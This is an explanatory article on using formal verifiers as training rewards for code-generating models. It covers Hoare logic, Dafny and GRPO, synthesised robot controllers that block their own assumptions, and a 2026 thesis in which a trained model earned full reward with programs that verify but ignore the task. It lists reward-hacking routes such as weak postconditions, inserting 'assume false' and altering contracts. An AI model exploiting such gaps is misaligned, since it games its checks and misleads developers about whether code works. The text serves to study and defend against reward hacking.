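# Formal specifications as training targets for code-generating models, and whether they can be gamed

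## Specifications, contracts and verifier rewards

A formal specification states in logic what a program must do. It normally has a precondition, which must be true of the input before the program runs, and a postcondition, which must be true of the result when the program ends. A verifier is a tool that tries to prove that a program meets its specification for every input the precondition allows. Writing these proofs takes so much expert labour that engineers have mostly reserved them for software where mistakes have serious consequences, such as operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic libraries.

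Developers use reinforcement learning to improve how well large language models program. The model writes programs, an automatic check scores them, and training makes high-scoring programs more likely. A verifier can also serve as this check. Its verdict covers every allowed input, but it checks programs only against the specification as written. If the specification allows programs that its author would reject, the model can earn the full reward for writing one, and training then makes such programs more common. This is a case of gaming, which means earning a reward without doing what its designers wanted to measure.

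A sorting routine is enough to show the problem. Suppose the author gives it a single postcondition, that the output is sorted. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the keyword `ensures` introduces a postcondition, and the following is a complete program:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
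}
```

For any two positions in the output `b`, the earlier element must not exceed the later one. An empty list has no positions, so a program that always returns an empty list meets this condition for every input `a` and verifies.

### Hoare triples

*Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) traces the idea of proving programs correct to Alan Turing and Robert Floyd. In 1949 Turing proposed that programmers attach definite assertions to a routine for someone else to check one by one, and in 1967 Floyd worked out a formal method for flowcharts. Hoare adapted the method to ordinary program text in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). His notation is now usually written {P} C {Q}, where P is the precondition, C the program and Q the postcondition. This means that if P is true before C starts, Q will be true when C ends.

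Hoare gave a rule for each kind of statement. The assignment rule works backwards from the postcondition. Q holds after `x := e` if Q with e substituted for x holds beforehand. For example, if the statement is `b := []` and the postcondition is "b is sorted", the substitution gives "[] is sorted", which is always true. So `{true} b := [] {b is sorted}` is a theorem with a one-step proof.

Under another of his rules, the rule of consequence, a program that guarantees Q also guarantees anything Q implies. This matters for gaming because weakening a postcondition can let more programs through but can't exclude any that met the stronger one.

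Loops take more work. Hoare's own example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, with all variables ranging over the nonnegative integers:

```
r := x; q := 0;
while y <= r do (r := r - y; q := 1 + q)
```

The postcondition is that q is the quotient and r the remainder, so x = r + y·q and r < y. The proof depends on a loop invariant, an assertion that holds before the first pass and that every pass preserves. Here the invariant is x = r + y·q. It holds at the start because r = x and q = 0. Each pass subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q, so r + y·q stays the same. The loop stops only when r < y, which together with the invariant gives the postcondition.

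The proof does not require y to be nonzero. If y = 0, the loop subtracts zero forever, yet the triple is still valid with "true" as its precondition. Hoare knew this and told his readers to interpret the notation with the proviso "provided that the program successfully terminates". This reading is now called partial correctness, which means that every run that starts in a state satisfying P and terminates ends in a state satisfying Q. Total correctness also requires every run that starts in a state satisfying P to terminate. Proving it requires a termination function, an integer expression that never falls below zero and shrinks on every pass through the loop. In the division program, r can serve as this function once the author adds y > 0 to the precondition. Without a termination proof, a model could game the specification by writing a routine that loops forever, because such a routine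 is partially correct for any postcondition.

### From a program to proof obligations

A verifier mechanises this reasoning. As Huang, Meyer and Oriol (2026), in *Combining Tests and Proofs for Better Software Verification*, describe it, the tool works out the weakest precondition of the program C for the postcondition Q, written wp(C, Q). This is the least demanding condition on the starting state under which C is sure to terminate with Q true. What remains is to prove

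P ⟹ wp(C, Q).

Many tools pass that formula to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether formulas about integers, arrays and similar objects can be true. The solver looks for a counterexample, meaning values that make the formula false, and the proof succeeds if none exists. Huang, Meyer and Oriol describe a routine that should find the largest element of an array but has a loop that stops one element too early. The solver's counterexample was an array of 11,800 elements, which their own tool reduced to two, 0 and 1.

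For the empty-list program, the formula is "true implies that [] is sorted", which has no counterexample. A second postcondition can require the output to be a permutation of the input, with the same elements, each occurring the same number of times. In Dafny this takes one more line, `ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)`. The formula becomes "true implies that [] is sorted and that [] is a permutation of a", and the input a = [0] refutes it. The new postcondition also rules out every other program that drops, repeats or invents elements. When Foley and Hoare proved Quicksort correct in 1971, they stated both conditions, which Apt and Olderog label *Sorted* and *Perm*. They also required the program to leave the array unchanged outside the stretch it was sorting.

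In practice the work runs through several stages. Dafny translates the program into an intermediate language called Boogie, a generator turns the Boogie program into logical formulas, and the solver Z3 tries to prove them. Each condition that has to hold for the proof to go through is a proof obligation. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, sort the obligations into five kinds:

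- postconditions, which must hold on exit;
- preconditions, which must hold wherever one routine calls another;
- safety conditions, such as array indices that stay within bounds;
- loop invariants, which must hold on entry and survive each pass;
- termination, which needs a measure that keeps decreasing.

The solver rarely finds loop invariants by itself, so somebody has to write them into the program, along with intermediate assertions and lemmas. These proof annotations help the verifier and do not change what the program does. A real sorting routine has at least one loop or recursive call and needs several annotations. The empty-list program needs none, so it is easier to verify as well as to write.

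A sound verifier never accepts a program that breaks its specification, but it can reject a correct one. Huang, Meyer and Oriol point out that a proof may fail because the program is wrong, the specification is wrong, an annotation is missing, or the task exceeds what the prover can do. A reward based on the verifier's result therefore gives some correct programs no credit.

Soundness also depends on the verifier's own code. In *Formalization of a Realistic Verification-Condition Generator for an Intermediate Verification Language*, Gladshtein and Leino (2026) used Dafny to prove the soundness of the formula generator for B3, a new intermediate language. Their proof shows that if every formula the generator emits is valid, the B3 program meets its specification. This covers only the middle of three stages, and the translations from the source language into B3 and from B3 into the solver's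 input remain unverified.

### Contracts, proved or checked at run time

Bertrand Meyer made preconditions and postconditions part of everyday programming under the name design by contract. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, compares a routine and its caller to a courier service and its customer. The customer must hand over a parcel of at most 5 kilograms and pay 100 francs. The courier must then deliver it within four hours, but owes nothing if the parcel is too heavy. Similarly, a routine's contract requires the caller to satisfy the precondition and the routine to satisfy the postcondition in return. Meyer also provides for class invariants, which apply to a whole class of objects. Each invariant is in effect added to both the precondition and the postcondition of every routine that the class offers to callers.

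Two of Meyer's observations bear directly on gaming. The first is that a missing clause is equivalent to the clause "True", which every state satisfies. The author who forgets to mention permutations has in effect written "True". The second is that a stronger precondition requires less of the routine, because the routine has no obligations when the precondition is not met.

A programmer can prove that code satisfies its contract, or have the program check the contract as it runs. In Eiffel, Meyer's language, the programmer chooses at compile time whether the program checks preconditions on entry to a routine, postconditions on exit, or neither. A violation raises an exception. The bug is in the caller if a precondition fails and in the routine if a postcondition fails.

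A proof covers every allowed input before the program runs, whereas a run-time check covers only the calls that happen. A sorting routine that fails on lists of more than a thousand elements therefore passes every check until it receives such a list. Run-time checks are also limited to conditions that a computer can evaluate. Eiffel in 1992 had no way to write "for all x", so Meyer advised programmers to call a function containing a loop instead. However, a run-time check needs no loop invariants and gives a definite answer for each call, while a prover may fail to verify a correct program. Either result could serve as a training reward, but the reward would have the same gaps as the contract. If the contract requires only that the output be sorted, a routine that always returns the empty list passes the run-time check on every call.

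### Why tests fell short as a reward

In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than fifty papers from 2018 to 2025. They found that systems that turn plain-language requests into programs, from CodeRL in 2022 onwards, generally base the reward on whether the program compiles and passes unit tests. They recommend this wherever such tests exist, because the alternatives, such as textual similarity to a reference solution, are less direct measures of what the program does.

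Tests cover only some of a program's possible inputs. Dijkstra remarked more than half a century ago that testing can reveal bugs but never prove their absence, and Hoare's 1969 paper describes the programmer who tries a reasonable variety of cases and then believes that the program always works. Ma and colleagues make the same complaint about training, where a model can pass the whole test suite and still be wrong on the inputs it omits. If the tests for a sorting routine are the lists [3, 1, 2] and [5, 4], a program can pass by storing those two answers and returning any other input unchanged. A verifier rejects this program, even with the weak postcondition, because it returns [9, 8] unsorted. Ma and colleagues also consider a learned reward model, a second network trained to estimate correctness. It has no fixed list of inputs, but it only approximates correctness, and a policy optimised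 against it drifts towards programs that score well without being right.

However, a test can reject a wrong program that a verifier accepts. A single test that [3, 1, 2] should give [1, 2, 3] rejects the empty-list program, while the verifier with the weak postcondition accepts it. The test fixes the entire output for one input, whereas a postcondition covers all inputs but may constrain the outputs very loosely.

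### From a verdict to a reward

Several recent training experiments turn the verdict into a learning signal with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each task the model under training, which the field calls the policy, writes a group of K programs. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, used groups of eight. The verifier checks each program, and in the simplest scheme program i receives a reward rᵢ of 1 if it verifies and 0 if it does not. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each program, which measures how far it did better or worse than the rest of its group:

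Âᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where μ is the mean reward of the group and σ its standard deviation. (Implementations add a tiny constant to σ, so as never to divide by zero.)

The advantage then drives the update. For every token of program i, meaning every word fragment the model produced, the algorithm forms the ratio ρ between the token's probability under the updated policy and its probability under the policy that wrote the program. It adjusts the policy to increase the average of

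min(ρ·Âᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Âᵢ).

Training makes tokens more likely when their program has a positive advantage and less likely when it has a negative one. The clip function holds ρ within a narrow band around 1, so moving the policy too far in one step does not improve the objective. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, used the same clipped objective but needed a second network to predict the eventual reward from an unfinished program. This prediction is hard when the verdict comes only at the end, and GRPO uses the group mean instead.

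Suppose the policy writes four programs for the sorting task. The table shows each program's reward and advantage, first with the postcondition "sorted" alone and then with the permutation clause added.

| Program | Reward, "sorted" | Advantage | Reward, "sorted" and "permutation" | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort with all its invariants | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Returns the empty list | 1 | +1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
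| Correct merge sort, one invariant missing | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Insertion sort that skips the last element | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |

With the weak postcondition, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Training reinforces the empty-list program exactly as much as the real sort, and discourages the correct merge sort because it lacks an invariant. With the permutation clause, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.433. Training then reinforces only the real sort, and does so more strongly than before because no other program earns the reward.

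That last effect can also favor the shortcut. Early in training, a group of eight might contain seven failed attempts at real sorting and one empty list. Under the weak postcondition, the mean reward is then 0.125, the standard deviation is 0.331 and the empty list's advantage is +2.65. Such a group is plausible, since Ma and colleagues report that most base models are far weaker at writing proofs than programs, and returning an empty list requires no proof annotations.

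If all the programs in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that task. Most discussions of this problem concern hard tasks, where every attempt fails, but the same thing happens when all eight programs pass by returning an empty list. Once the policy returns only empty lists, the verdicts contain no signal that could move it back toward sorting.

### What a specification admits

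*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats a specification as a set of behaviours, each a pair of an input x and an output y. The specification admits a pair when Pre(x) ⟹ Post(x, y) is true, so it admits any output for an input outside the precondition. A program that terminates on every allowed input meets the specification when all the pairs it can produce are in the set. Let A be the set of programs that meet the specification, and let I be the set of programs its author would accept. A sound verifier rewards only programs in A, and it can reward any of them that has the annotations needed for the solver to complete the proof. If we ignore the solver's limits, a fixed specification can be gamed exactly when A contains a program outside I.

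Hoare wrote that the most important property of a program is whether it accomplishes its user's intentions, and that his techniques could prove this if someone could describe those intentions rigorously.

With the postcondition "sorted", A contains every correct sorting program, but also the program that returns [], the one that always returns [7], and the one that returns as many zeros as the input has elements. The permutation clause removes all three. A list of integers has only one sorted arrangement, so the two clauses together fix the output for every input. That uniqueness depends on the ordering. *Djinnlang* (2026), which describes a language whose compiler uses a language model to write the implementations, also defines sorting through the permutations of a list. To show that the result is unique, the implementer has to prove that ≤ is a total order on the integers, and for a type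 without such an order the verifier flags the problem. If the specification only requires customer records to be sorted by surname, two people called Smith may come out in either order. If the specification's author wanted them left in their original order, A again contains programs that the author would reject.

A specification can determine the output completely and still leave out something its author cares about. Even for integers, a routine that tries one permutation after another until it finds a sorted one satisfies both clauses, although a list of twenty different numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ permutations. Huang, Meyer and Oriol accept that some properties, including performance, may be difficult or impossible to state formally.

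These gaps occur in practice. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), a collection of tasks in which a language model must write code that passes formal verification, reports a problem whose specification was meant to describe sorting a list and removing its duplicates. It required the result to be sorted and, for every x, that x be in the result exactly when it is in the input and occurs once in the result. The empty list satisfies this specification because no x occurs in it, which makes both sides of "exactly when" false. The model returned the empty list, and the proof checker accepted it. Any sorted selection from the input without repeats would also have passed. The specification was presumably meant to state two separate conditions, that the result has the same members as the input and that none of them occurs twice, but it combined them into one. The formula looks right at a glance,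 which may be why it ended up in a published benchmark. Because a vacuous specification such as `ensures true` also verifies, *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024) describes testing specifications by altering a correct output and checking that verification then fails.

The set argument shows that an unintended program can earn the reward, but whether a policy finds one during training is an empirical question. GRPO can reinforce only what the policy has already sampled. How soon the policy samples an unintended program depends on the model, the tasks and how much easier the shortcut is to prove than the intended solution. Tan found that training on Dafny tasks did produce such programs, and named this specification hacking.

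A weak postcondition is one of six routes to an unearned reward. On the sorting task they look like this:

- **Weak postcondition:** the author required only a sorted output, and the program returns the empty list.
- **Over-strong precondition:** the author allowed only lists of at most one element, and the program returns its input unchanged.
- **Non-termination under partial correctness:** the program loops for ever, so no run ever ends with a wrong result.
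- **Altered specification:** the model replaces the postcondition with `ensures true` before it submits the program.
- **Assumed proof:** the model inserts `assume false`, from which the verifier can derive anything.
- **Flaw in the checker:** an error in the verifier makes it accept a program that breaks its specification.

Each exploit needs a different defence. A verifier that requires a termination measure rejects the endless loop. Tan compares the `requires` and `ensures` clauses of the submitted program with the originals to catch an altered specification, and searches for constructs such as `assume false` to catch an assumed proof. Ma and colleagues run a similar audit on every submission. The empty-list program passes both checks because the model left the specification unchanged.

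## Synthesised controllers that break their own assumptions

Programs that meet a specification but defeat its purpose also occur without a trained model. Reactive synthesis computes a program directly from its specification, without examples or rewards. The programs are controllers that run indefinitely and respond to inputs from their environment, such as those for an on-chip bus or a patrol robot. An engineer describes the required behaviour in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The synthesis tool treats the task as a game in which the environment chooses the inputs and the controller chooses the outputs. It either finds a strategy that meets the specification whatever the inputs are, or reports that the specification is unrealisable, meaning no such strategy exists.

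Few controllers can do their work in every environment. A robot can't patrol two rooms if the door between them never opens. Specifications therefore usually take an assume-guarantee form:

assumptions → guarantees

The specification requires the controller to deliver the guarantees if the environment meets the assumptions. An assumption is like a precondition, except that it covers the whole run, including how the environment responds to the controller, so the controller's actions can make it false. Because the specification is an implication, it is true whenever the assumptions are false. A controller that makes them false therefore meets the specification even if it fails to deliver the guarantees.

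*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares a controller that breaks its own assumptions to a coach who promises the team's owners a win if no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

### The controller that never grants

Their first formal example has a client that sends requests, r, and a controller that answers with grants, g. At each time step either signal can be on or off. The specification is

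```
(GF r  ∧  G(r → X(¬r W g)))  →  G(r → X g)
```

Here G means "at every step from now on", F "at some step from now on" and X "at the next step". The formula ¬r W g means that r stays off until g comes on, or for ever if g never does. The specification has two assumptions and one guarantee:

- persistence, GF r: the client makes infinitely many requests;
- patience, G(r → X(¬r W g)): after a request, the client makes no other until it gets a grant;
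- service, G(r → X g): the controller grants every request at the next step.

The intended controller stores whether r was on at the previous step and turns g on if it was. However, a controller that never turns g on also meets the specification. If the client makes only finitely many requests, persistence is false. If it makes infinitely many, some request follows another with no grant in between, so patience is false. The left-hand side of the implication is therefore false on every run, which makes the implication true.

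| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted controller: r | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unwanted controller: g | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wanted controller: r | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wanted controller: g | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the unwanted controller, the client in the table makes one request and then waits for ever, which breaks persistence. If it asked again at step 3, it would break patience instead. With the wanted controller, each grant comes so promptly that the client can ask at every step without breaking patience, so it can meet both assumptions by continuing to ask.

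Standard synthesis ranks the two controllers equally because it counts a failure only when the assumptions hold and the guarantees don't. The proof that the unwanted controller meets the specification never uses the guarantee, so it would still work if the guarantee were "false".

### Robots that trap their obstacles

Synthesis from unrestricted linear temporal logic takes doubly exponential time, so practical tools mostly accept a restricted class of specifications called GR(1), short for Generalised Reactivity of rank 1. *Spectra* (2019), which describes a specification language for such tools, defines GR(1) by assumptions and guarantees about the initial state, every state (safety), or what must happen infinitely often (liveness). In *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011) treat synthesis as a game and solve it in a number of symbolic steps proportional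 to m·n·N², for m liveness assumptions, n liveness guarantees and N states. They used the method to synthesise an arbiter for an industrial chip bus, and roboticists have since widely adopted it.

In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) ran slugs, a GR(1) synthesis tool, on a maze three cells wide and two high. Walls block movement between the rows except in the middle column. A robot has to keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners, but a moving obstacle could prevent it from ever crossing by staying in the middle column. The specification therefore assumes that the obstacle keeps visiting the other two corners.

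A sensible robot would wait for the obstacle to cross and then cross. In the strategy generated by slugs, once the obstacle has moved to the upper row, the robot drives into the lower left corner and stays there. The obstacle can then never visit that corner again, which makes the assumption false, so the robot no longer has to patrol. If the obstacle lingers at the start, the robot parks permanently in the middle passage. Majumdar and colleagues tried five maze sizes, and the standard algorithm returned a blocking strategy for every one.

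*Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans* (Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem, 2015) describes a similar experiment, in which a patrolling robot shared a 15 by 8 grid with an obstacle that could be a person or another robot. The specification assumed that the obstacle would eventually move away if the two stood next to each other for long. Unless the robot was already close to its goal, the synthesised controller sometimes made it corner the obstacle, which then could not move away.

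Ehlers and colleagues traced this to the order in which the algorithm works. It computes, in rounds, the positions from which the controller can win, then builds the strategy from the moves it found earliest so that the controller doesn't loop without reaching its goal. A position where the environment has no legal move counts as an immediate win, so the algorithm may find it before it finds the longer route to the goal. The algorithm also doesn't distinguish between waiting for the environment to do its part and preventing it from doing so.

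### Repairs and their limits

An engineer could rewrite the assumptions by hand. Suppose a specification assumes that a door opens infinitely often, but never while the robot stands just inside it. If the robot stands there forever, the two assumptions cannot both hold. The engineer could add an exception for this case, but Ehlers and colleagues point out that such cases can be numerous and hard to find, and that searching for them would defeat the purpose of synthesis.

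D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues (2010), in *Synthesis of Live Behaviour Models*, instead defined which controllers are acceptable. A best-effort controller may make the assumptions impossible to meet only where no other valid controller could have kept them possible. This rules out the controller that never grants, since the intended controller keeps both assumptions possible. But the definition still allows some controllers to block the assumptions unnecessarily. One of the paper's example controllers can choose between two opening moves. After one of them, it meets both the assumptions and the goals. After the other, the assumptions could hold only if the goals failed, so every valid controller has to block them from then on. The controller counts as best-effort even though it didn't need to make that second move. The stricter definition of an assumption-preserving controller requires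 that it never prevent the environment from meeting the assumptions.

They also found a way to test the specification itself. The test keeps the assumptions, replaces the liveness guarantees with "false", and uses the tool to search for a controller from each state of the environment. Any controller it finds must work by breaking the assumptions. If it finds none, every controller for the original specification is assumption-preserving.

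Their running example fails the test. A robot arm carries two types of product between an oven, a drill and a press, on the assumption that raw products of both types keep arriving. To keep the model finite, they let finished products return as raw ones. The supply then depends on the arm, so an arm that does nothing makes the assumption false and thereby meets the specification. They suggest assuming instead that every product placed on the out tray eventually reappears on the in tray. An idle arm doesn't violate that assumption, so idling no longer satisfies the specification. The test is strict, though, and the request-and-grant specification also fails it, because no client can be both persistent and patient if the controller never grants anything.

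The way GR(1) synthesis interprets the implication partly fixes the problem. The controller must keep its safety guarantees at least until the environment breaks a safety assumption. In the table's first run, the client asks at step 1 and the unwanted controller breaks the service guarantee at step 2, before the client has broken any safety assumption. Persistence is a liveness assumption, which no finite part of a run can break, so the unwanted controller loses.

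This reading can also expose a contradictory specification. In an example from Bloem and colleagues' 2011 paper, the environment must keep x on and make x and y equal infinitely often, while the controller must keep y equal to x and turn y off infinitely often. The controller can't do both while x stays on. The tool still returns a controller under the plain implication, one that sets y to the opposite of x so that the two are never equal, but under the GR(1) reading it reports that the specification is unrealisable.

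This protection fails when the guarantee is also a liveness property. If the guarantee requires a grant only eventually, G(r → F g), rather than at the next step, a controller that never grants doesn't break it at any particular step, and it wins again. The maze example has the same weakness because the robot's task and the assumption about the obstacle are both liveness properties.

Majumdar and colleagues therefore added a requirement called non-conflictingness, which says that after any finite stretch of play, the environment must still have some way to continue that meets its liveness assumptions. The robot in the corner violates this requirement as soon as it settles there. The controller that never grants also violates it, under either version of the guarantee. Ehlers and colleagues had built a very similar condition into slugs in 2015.

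No further clause in the specification could enforce this requirement, because formulas of this kind are evaluated on each run separately. A run in which the obstacle never returns to its corner looks the same whether the robot blocked it or the obstacle could have returned but didn't. Telling these cases apart requires checking what else could have happened, so the synthesis algorithm has to enforce the requirement.

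The new algorithm has the same asymptotic cost in symbolic steps as the old one, but in practice it was slower and its controllers were much larger:

| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard algorithm, blocking | Non-conflicting algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 s | 46 states, under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 34 states, under 1 s | 1,401 states, 8 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s |
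| 25 × 2 | 94 states, under 1 s | 2,144 states, 4 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s |

Much of the difference in size arises because blocking the obstacle is far simpler than doing the task, just as returning an empty list is simpler than sorting one. When Majumdar and colleagues let the obstacle jump over the robot, which made blocking ineffective, the standard controller for the 3 × 20 maze grew from 64 states to 3,926, compared with 6,000 for the non-conflicting one. Ehlers and colleagues saw little increase in time on their small grid, but on a 32 × 32 maze the time rose from about 28 seconds to 464.

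Non-conflictingness also depends on how accurately the specification models the environment. If the obstacle must recharge its battery in the lower left corner before it can go to the upper right, and the specification omits this, the robot may leave it a route that it cannot actually take. Some specifications have no non-conflicting controller, for example when the environment can always manoeuvre itself into a dead end.

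None of these requirements makes a controller useful after the environment breaks an assumption on its own. Bloem and colleagues (2014) describe an air traffic system specified for fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals. Once too many planes arrive, the implication is true for the rest of the run, and a synthesised controller may stop serving planes. They compared eleven approaches and found none that both handled this case and met their other goals, which included cooperating with the environment.

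### What carries over to trained models

A synthesis tool has no learned biases, and its algorithm is exact. If it returns a controller that parks a robot in a passage forever, that controller meets the specification as written. The problem is therefore in the specification, which allows controllers that its author would reject. The algorithm only determines which of the allowed controllers the engineer gets.

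The same thing can happen without any assumptions. Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019), in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, specify an arbiter that must eventually answer every request from two processes and never grant both at once. An arbiter that alternates grants between them, ignoring the requests, meets this specification. As a repair, they suggest requiring that, at every step, a process is requesting if and only if it eventually receives a grant, G(r ↔ F g). This formula is too strong because it forbids any grant to a process after a step where that process is idle, even though a later request would require one. A synthesis tool would report this error as unrealisable. Kress-Gazit and Torfah note that a specification that is too weak is harder to detect, because the tool still returns a controller.

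*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) warns that engineers may choose assumptions to make synthesis succeed rather than to describe the real environment. Such assumptions are a form of over-strong precondition.

None of this predicts how often a trained model will write such programs. The blocking trick depends on continuing interaction, and a Dafny method like `Sort`, which receives its input before it starts, can't make its own precondition false. The synthesis algorithm also works through the whole game, while a policy learns only from what it samples. And a policy starts from human code, where a routine named `Sort` nearly always sorts. That could lead it to write the intended program even when returning the empty list would earn the same reward.

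## Training on fixed Dafny specifications

In an experiment for a May 2026 MIT master's thesis, Tan trained a language model to write Dafny programs for specifications it was not allowed to change, with rewards based on the verifier's verdict. On at least some tasks, the model stopped writing the intended program during training and ended up writing programs that verified but ignored the problem.

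### Specifications translated from contest problems

The tasks came from *A benchmark for vericoding*, which Tan co-authored. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications, 3,029 of them in Dafny and the rest in Verus and Lean. Tan used the part derived from APPS, an older set of programming-contest problems. Each APPS problem has an English description and some test cases but no formal specification. A language model wrote the Dafny specifications, with a model acting as judge.

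The builders read five successful solutions for each combination of language and source, and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated. They also expected specifications to reveal parts of the solution, and considered it the specification writer's job to prevent this. Their published quality score deducts points for problems such as near-duplicates and placeholder values, but not for weak specifications, bad translations or revealed solutions. The APPS tasks scored highest among the Dafny sources, at 97.7 out of 100.

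Tan trained on 618 tasks and held back 265 for validation. The total, 883, is the number of Dafny specifications the dataset's builders generated from APPS before their checks reduced the set to 677. The run therefore probably included tasks that failed those checks, some of which may not compile.

### The training run

Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. Each prompt contained the problem in English, the specification, any helper functions and a method with an empty body. Tan used GRPO on groups of eight programs, with refinements from a variant called DAPO. One refinement discards any group whose programs all score the same. Tan also switched off the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model. That penalty might have helped preserve human coding habits.

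A script first tried to build each program without verifying it, then ran the verifier. A program scored 1.0 if it verified, 0.1 if it only built, and 0 if it did neither. It also scored 0 if its contract differed from the original or if it used a construct such as `assume false` that switches verification off.

Mean reward on the validation tasks, with one program per task, rose from 0.022 before training to 0.581 at step 430. By step 500 it had fallen to 0.539, while mean reward on the training tasks had reached 0.752. Tan interprets the widening gap as overfitting. At step 500, the run had gone through the training set about 13 times and called the verifier roughly 200,000 times.

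The thesis's abstract reports this as an increase in "verified reward from 2.2% to 58.1%", which is easy to misread as the share of programs that verified. If v is that share and b is the share that only built, the mean reward is

v + 0.1·b, with v + b ≤ 1.

With a mean of 0.581, the share of programs that verified is between 53.4%, if all the others built, and 58.1%, if none did. The starting share is much less certain, because a mean of 0.022 could result from 2.2% of programs verifying and no others building, or from 22% building and none verifying.

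Even the lower bound of 53.4% is surprisingly high for a model this small. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given five attempts per task and the verifier's error messages, solved 40.8% of the benchmark's 677 APPS tasks. The two sets of tasks aren't identical, and Tan's model had trained on similar problems, but the result is surprising enough to justify examining the programs themselves.

### Two programs that earned the full reward

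Tan inspected some of the validation programs and found specification hacking. The first published example is a task named Cowbell Packing. Leaving out the precondition, the model's solution was:

```
method solve(n: int, k: int, L: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures result >= 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

This appears to be a known contest problem in which the goal is to find the smallest box size that lets k boxes hold n cowbells of given sizes, with at most two cowbells per box. For cowbells of sizes 2 and 5 and one box, the answer is 7. The postcondition requires only a nonnegative result, so a program that returns 0 for every input satisfies it. The prompt included the English description, but the reward didn't depend on it.

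The model did not contribute to the weakness of this contract, whereas the model in *Re:Form* (2025) earned its reward by writing weak specifications itself.

The second example, Farm-area, has a much stronger postcondition:

```
function RemainingFarmArea(a: int, b: int): int
{ a * b - a - b + 1 }

method solve(a: int, b: int) returns (result: int)
  ensures result == RemainingFarmArea(a, b)
{
  result := RemainingFarmArea(a, b);
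}
```

The formula equals (a − 1)(b − 1), the area left on an a-by-b farm after two roads one unit wide cross it at right angles. The model only had to call the function that the specification already defined, which Tan calls specification leakage.

The Cowbell Packing specification allows almost any behaviour, and the program written for it is wrong. The Farm-area program is correct, because its specification fixes the output for every input and no program that verifies can return a wrong answer. Whether the Farm-area program counts as gaming depends on the purpose of the reward. A customer who wants working software loses nothing. But a developer who wants the model to get better at programming has given full reward for copying a function's name, and the model has had no practice in finding the formula or proving anything about it.

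Leakage is hard to avoid with contest problems of this kind because the answer is usually a number, and the easiest way to specify that number completely is to define a function that computes it. *A benchmark for vericoding* gives two other APPS tasks as an example of near-duplicates. Both tasks are to count the multiples of a number in a given range, and both specifications define a function that computes the count by division, then require the result to equal that function's value.

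Declaring the helper as a ghost function, as the benchmark does in places, partly fixes this. The verifier can reason about a ghost function, but executable code can't call it. In Farm-area the model would then have had to write `a * b - a - b + 1` itself, although it could still have copied the formula from the line above. For the counting tasks, it would be better to define the answer as the size of the set of multiples in the range, without saying how to compute it. The model would then have to find the division formula, or write a loop, and prove that it gives the size of that set. Both the specification and the proof are harder to write this way, which may be why a translating model tends to specify how to compute the answer instead.

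Tan also noticed a milder effect of the 0.1 for building. Some outputs settled into templates that compiled but did not verify.

### How much of the reward was gaming?

Tan's thesis gives no count of the verified programs that exploited their specifications. The training software logged outputs for five of the 265 validation prompts at every validation checkpoint, and the diagnosis rests on those outputs. Tan describes the inspection as diagnostic rather than exhaustive.

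Two measurements on the same five prompts weakly support the diagnosis. The programs that verified were short, often a single line or a call to a helper, and the outputs became almost identical from one checkpoint to the next. Trivial solutions would produce this pattern, but so would correct solutions to easy problems, because training doesn't push a policy to change a short program that already works.

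The thesis defines a "hack rate", the share of verified programs that changed the contract or used a forbidden construct, but reports no value. A value wouldn't have helped much here, because the cowbell and farm programs leave the contract intact and use nothing forbidden, so they count as honest successes under that definition.

Tan scored the validation programs with the verifier alone. The APPS test cases could have provided a better measure, because they reflect what the problem's author wanted, independently of the translated specification. A single ordinary test would reject the program that returns 0. The tests would have needed some conversion, since a Dafny method takes typed arguments while many contest programs read text. They would not have flagged the farm program, but they would have shown how many of the verified programs were wrong.

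### Filtering the tasks

To fix this, Tan removed the bad specifications. Claude Opus 4.5 graded every Dafny task in the benchmark from 0 to 3 on difficulty, on how faithfully the specification matched the English description, and on how much of the solution the specification revealed (leakage). Tan kept tasks with a faithfulness of at least 2 and a difficulty of at least 1, and also screened for leakage but did not require a grade of 0. The exact limit on leakage is unclear because the printed formula lists faithfulness twice and omits leakage.

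The filter reduced 2,334 tasks to 1,149, of which 919 were for training and 230 for testing. It hit the APPS tasks hardest:

| Source | Dafny tasks | Kept | Share kept | Benchmark's quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 677 | 196 | 29% | 97.7 |
| NumPy Triple | 603 | 309 | 51% | 96.5 |
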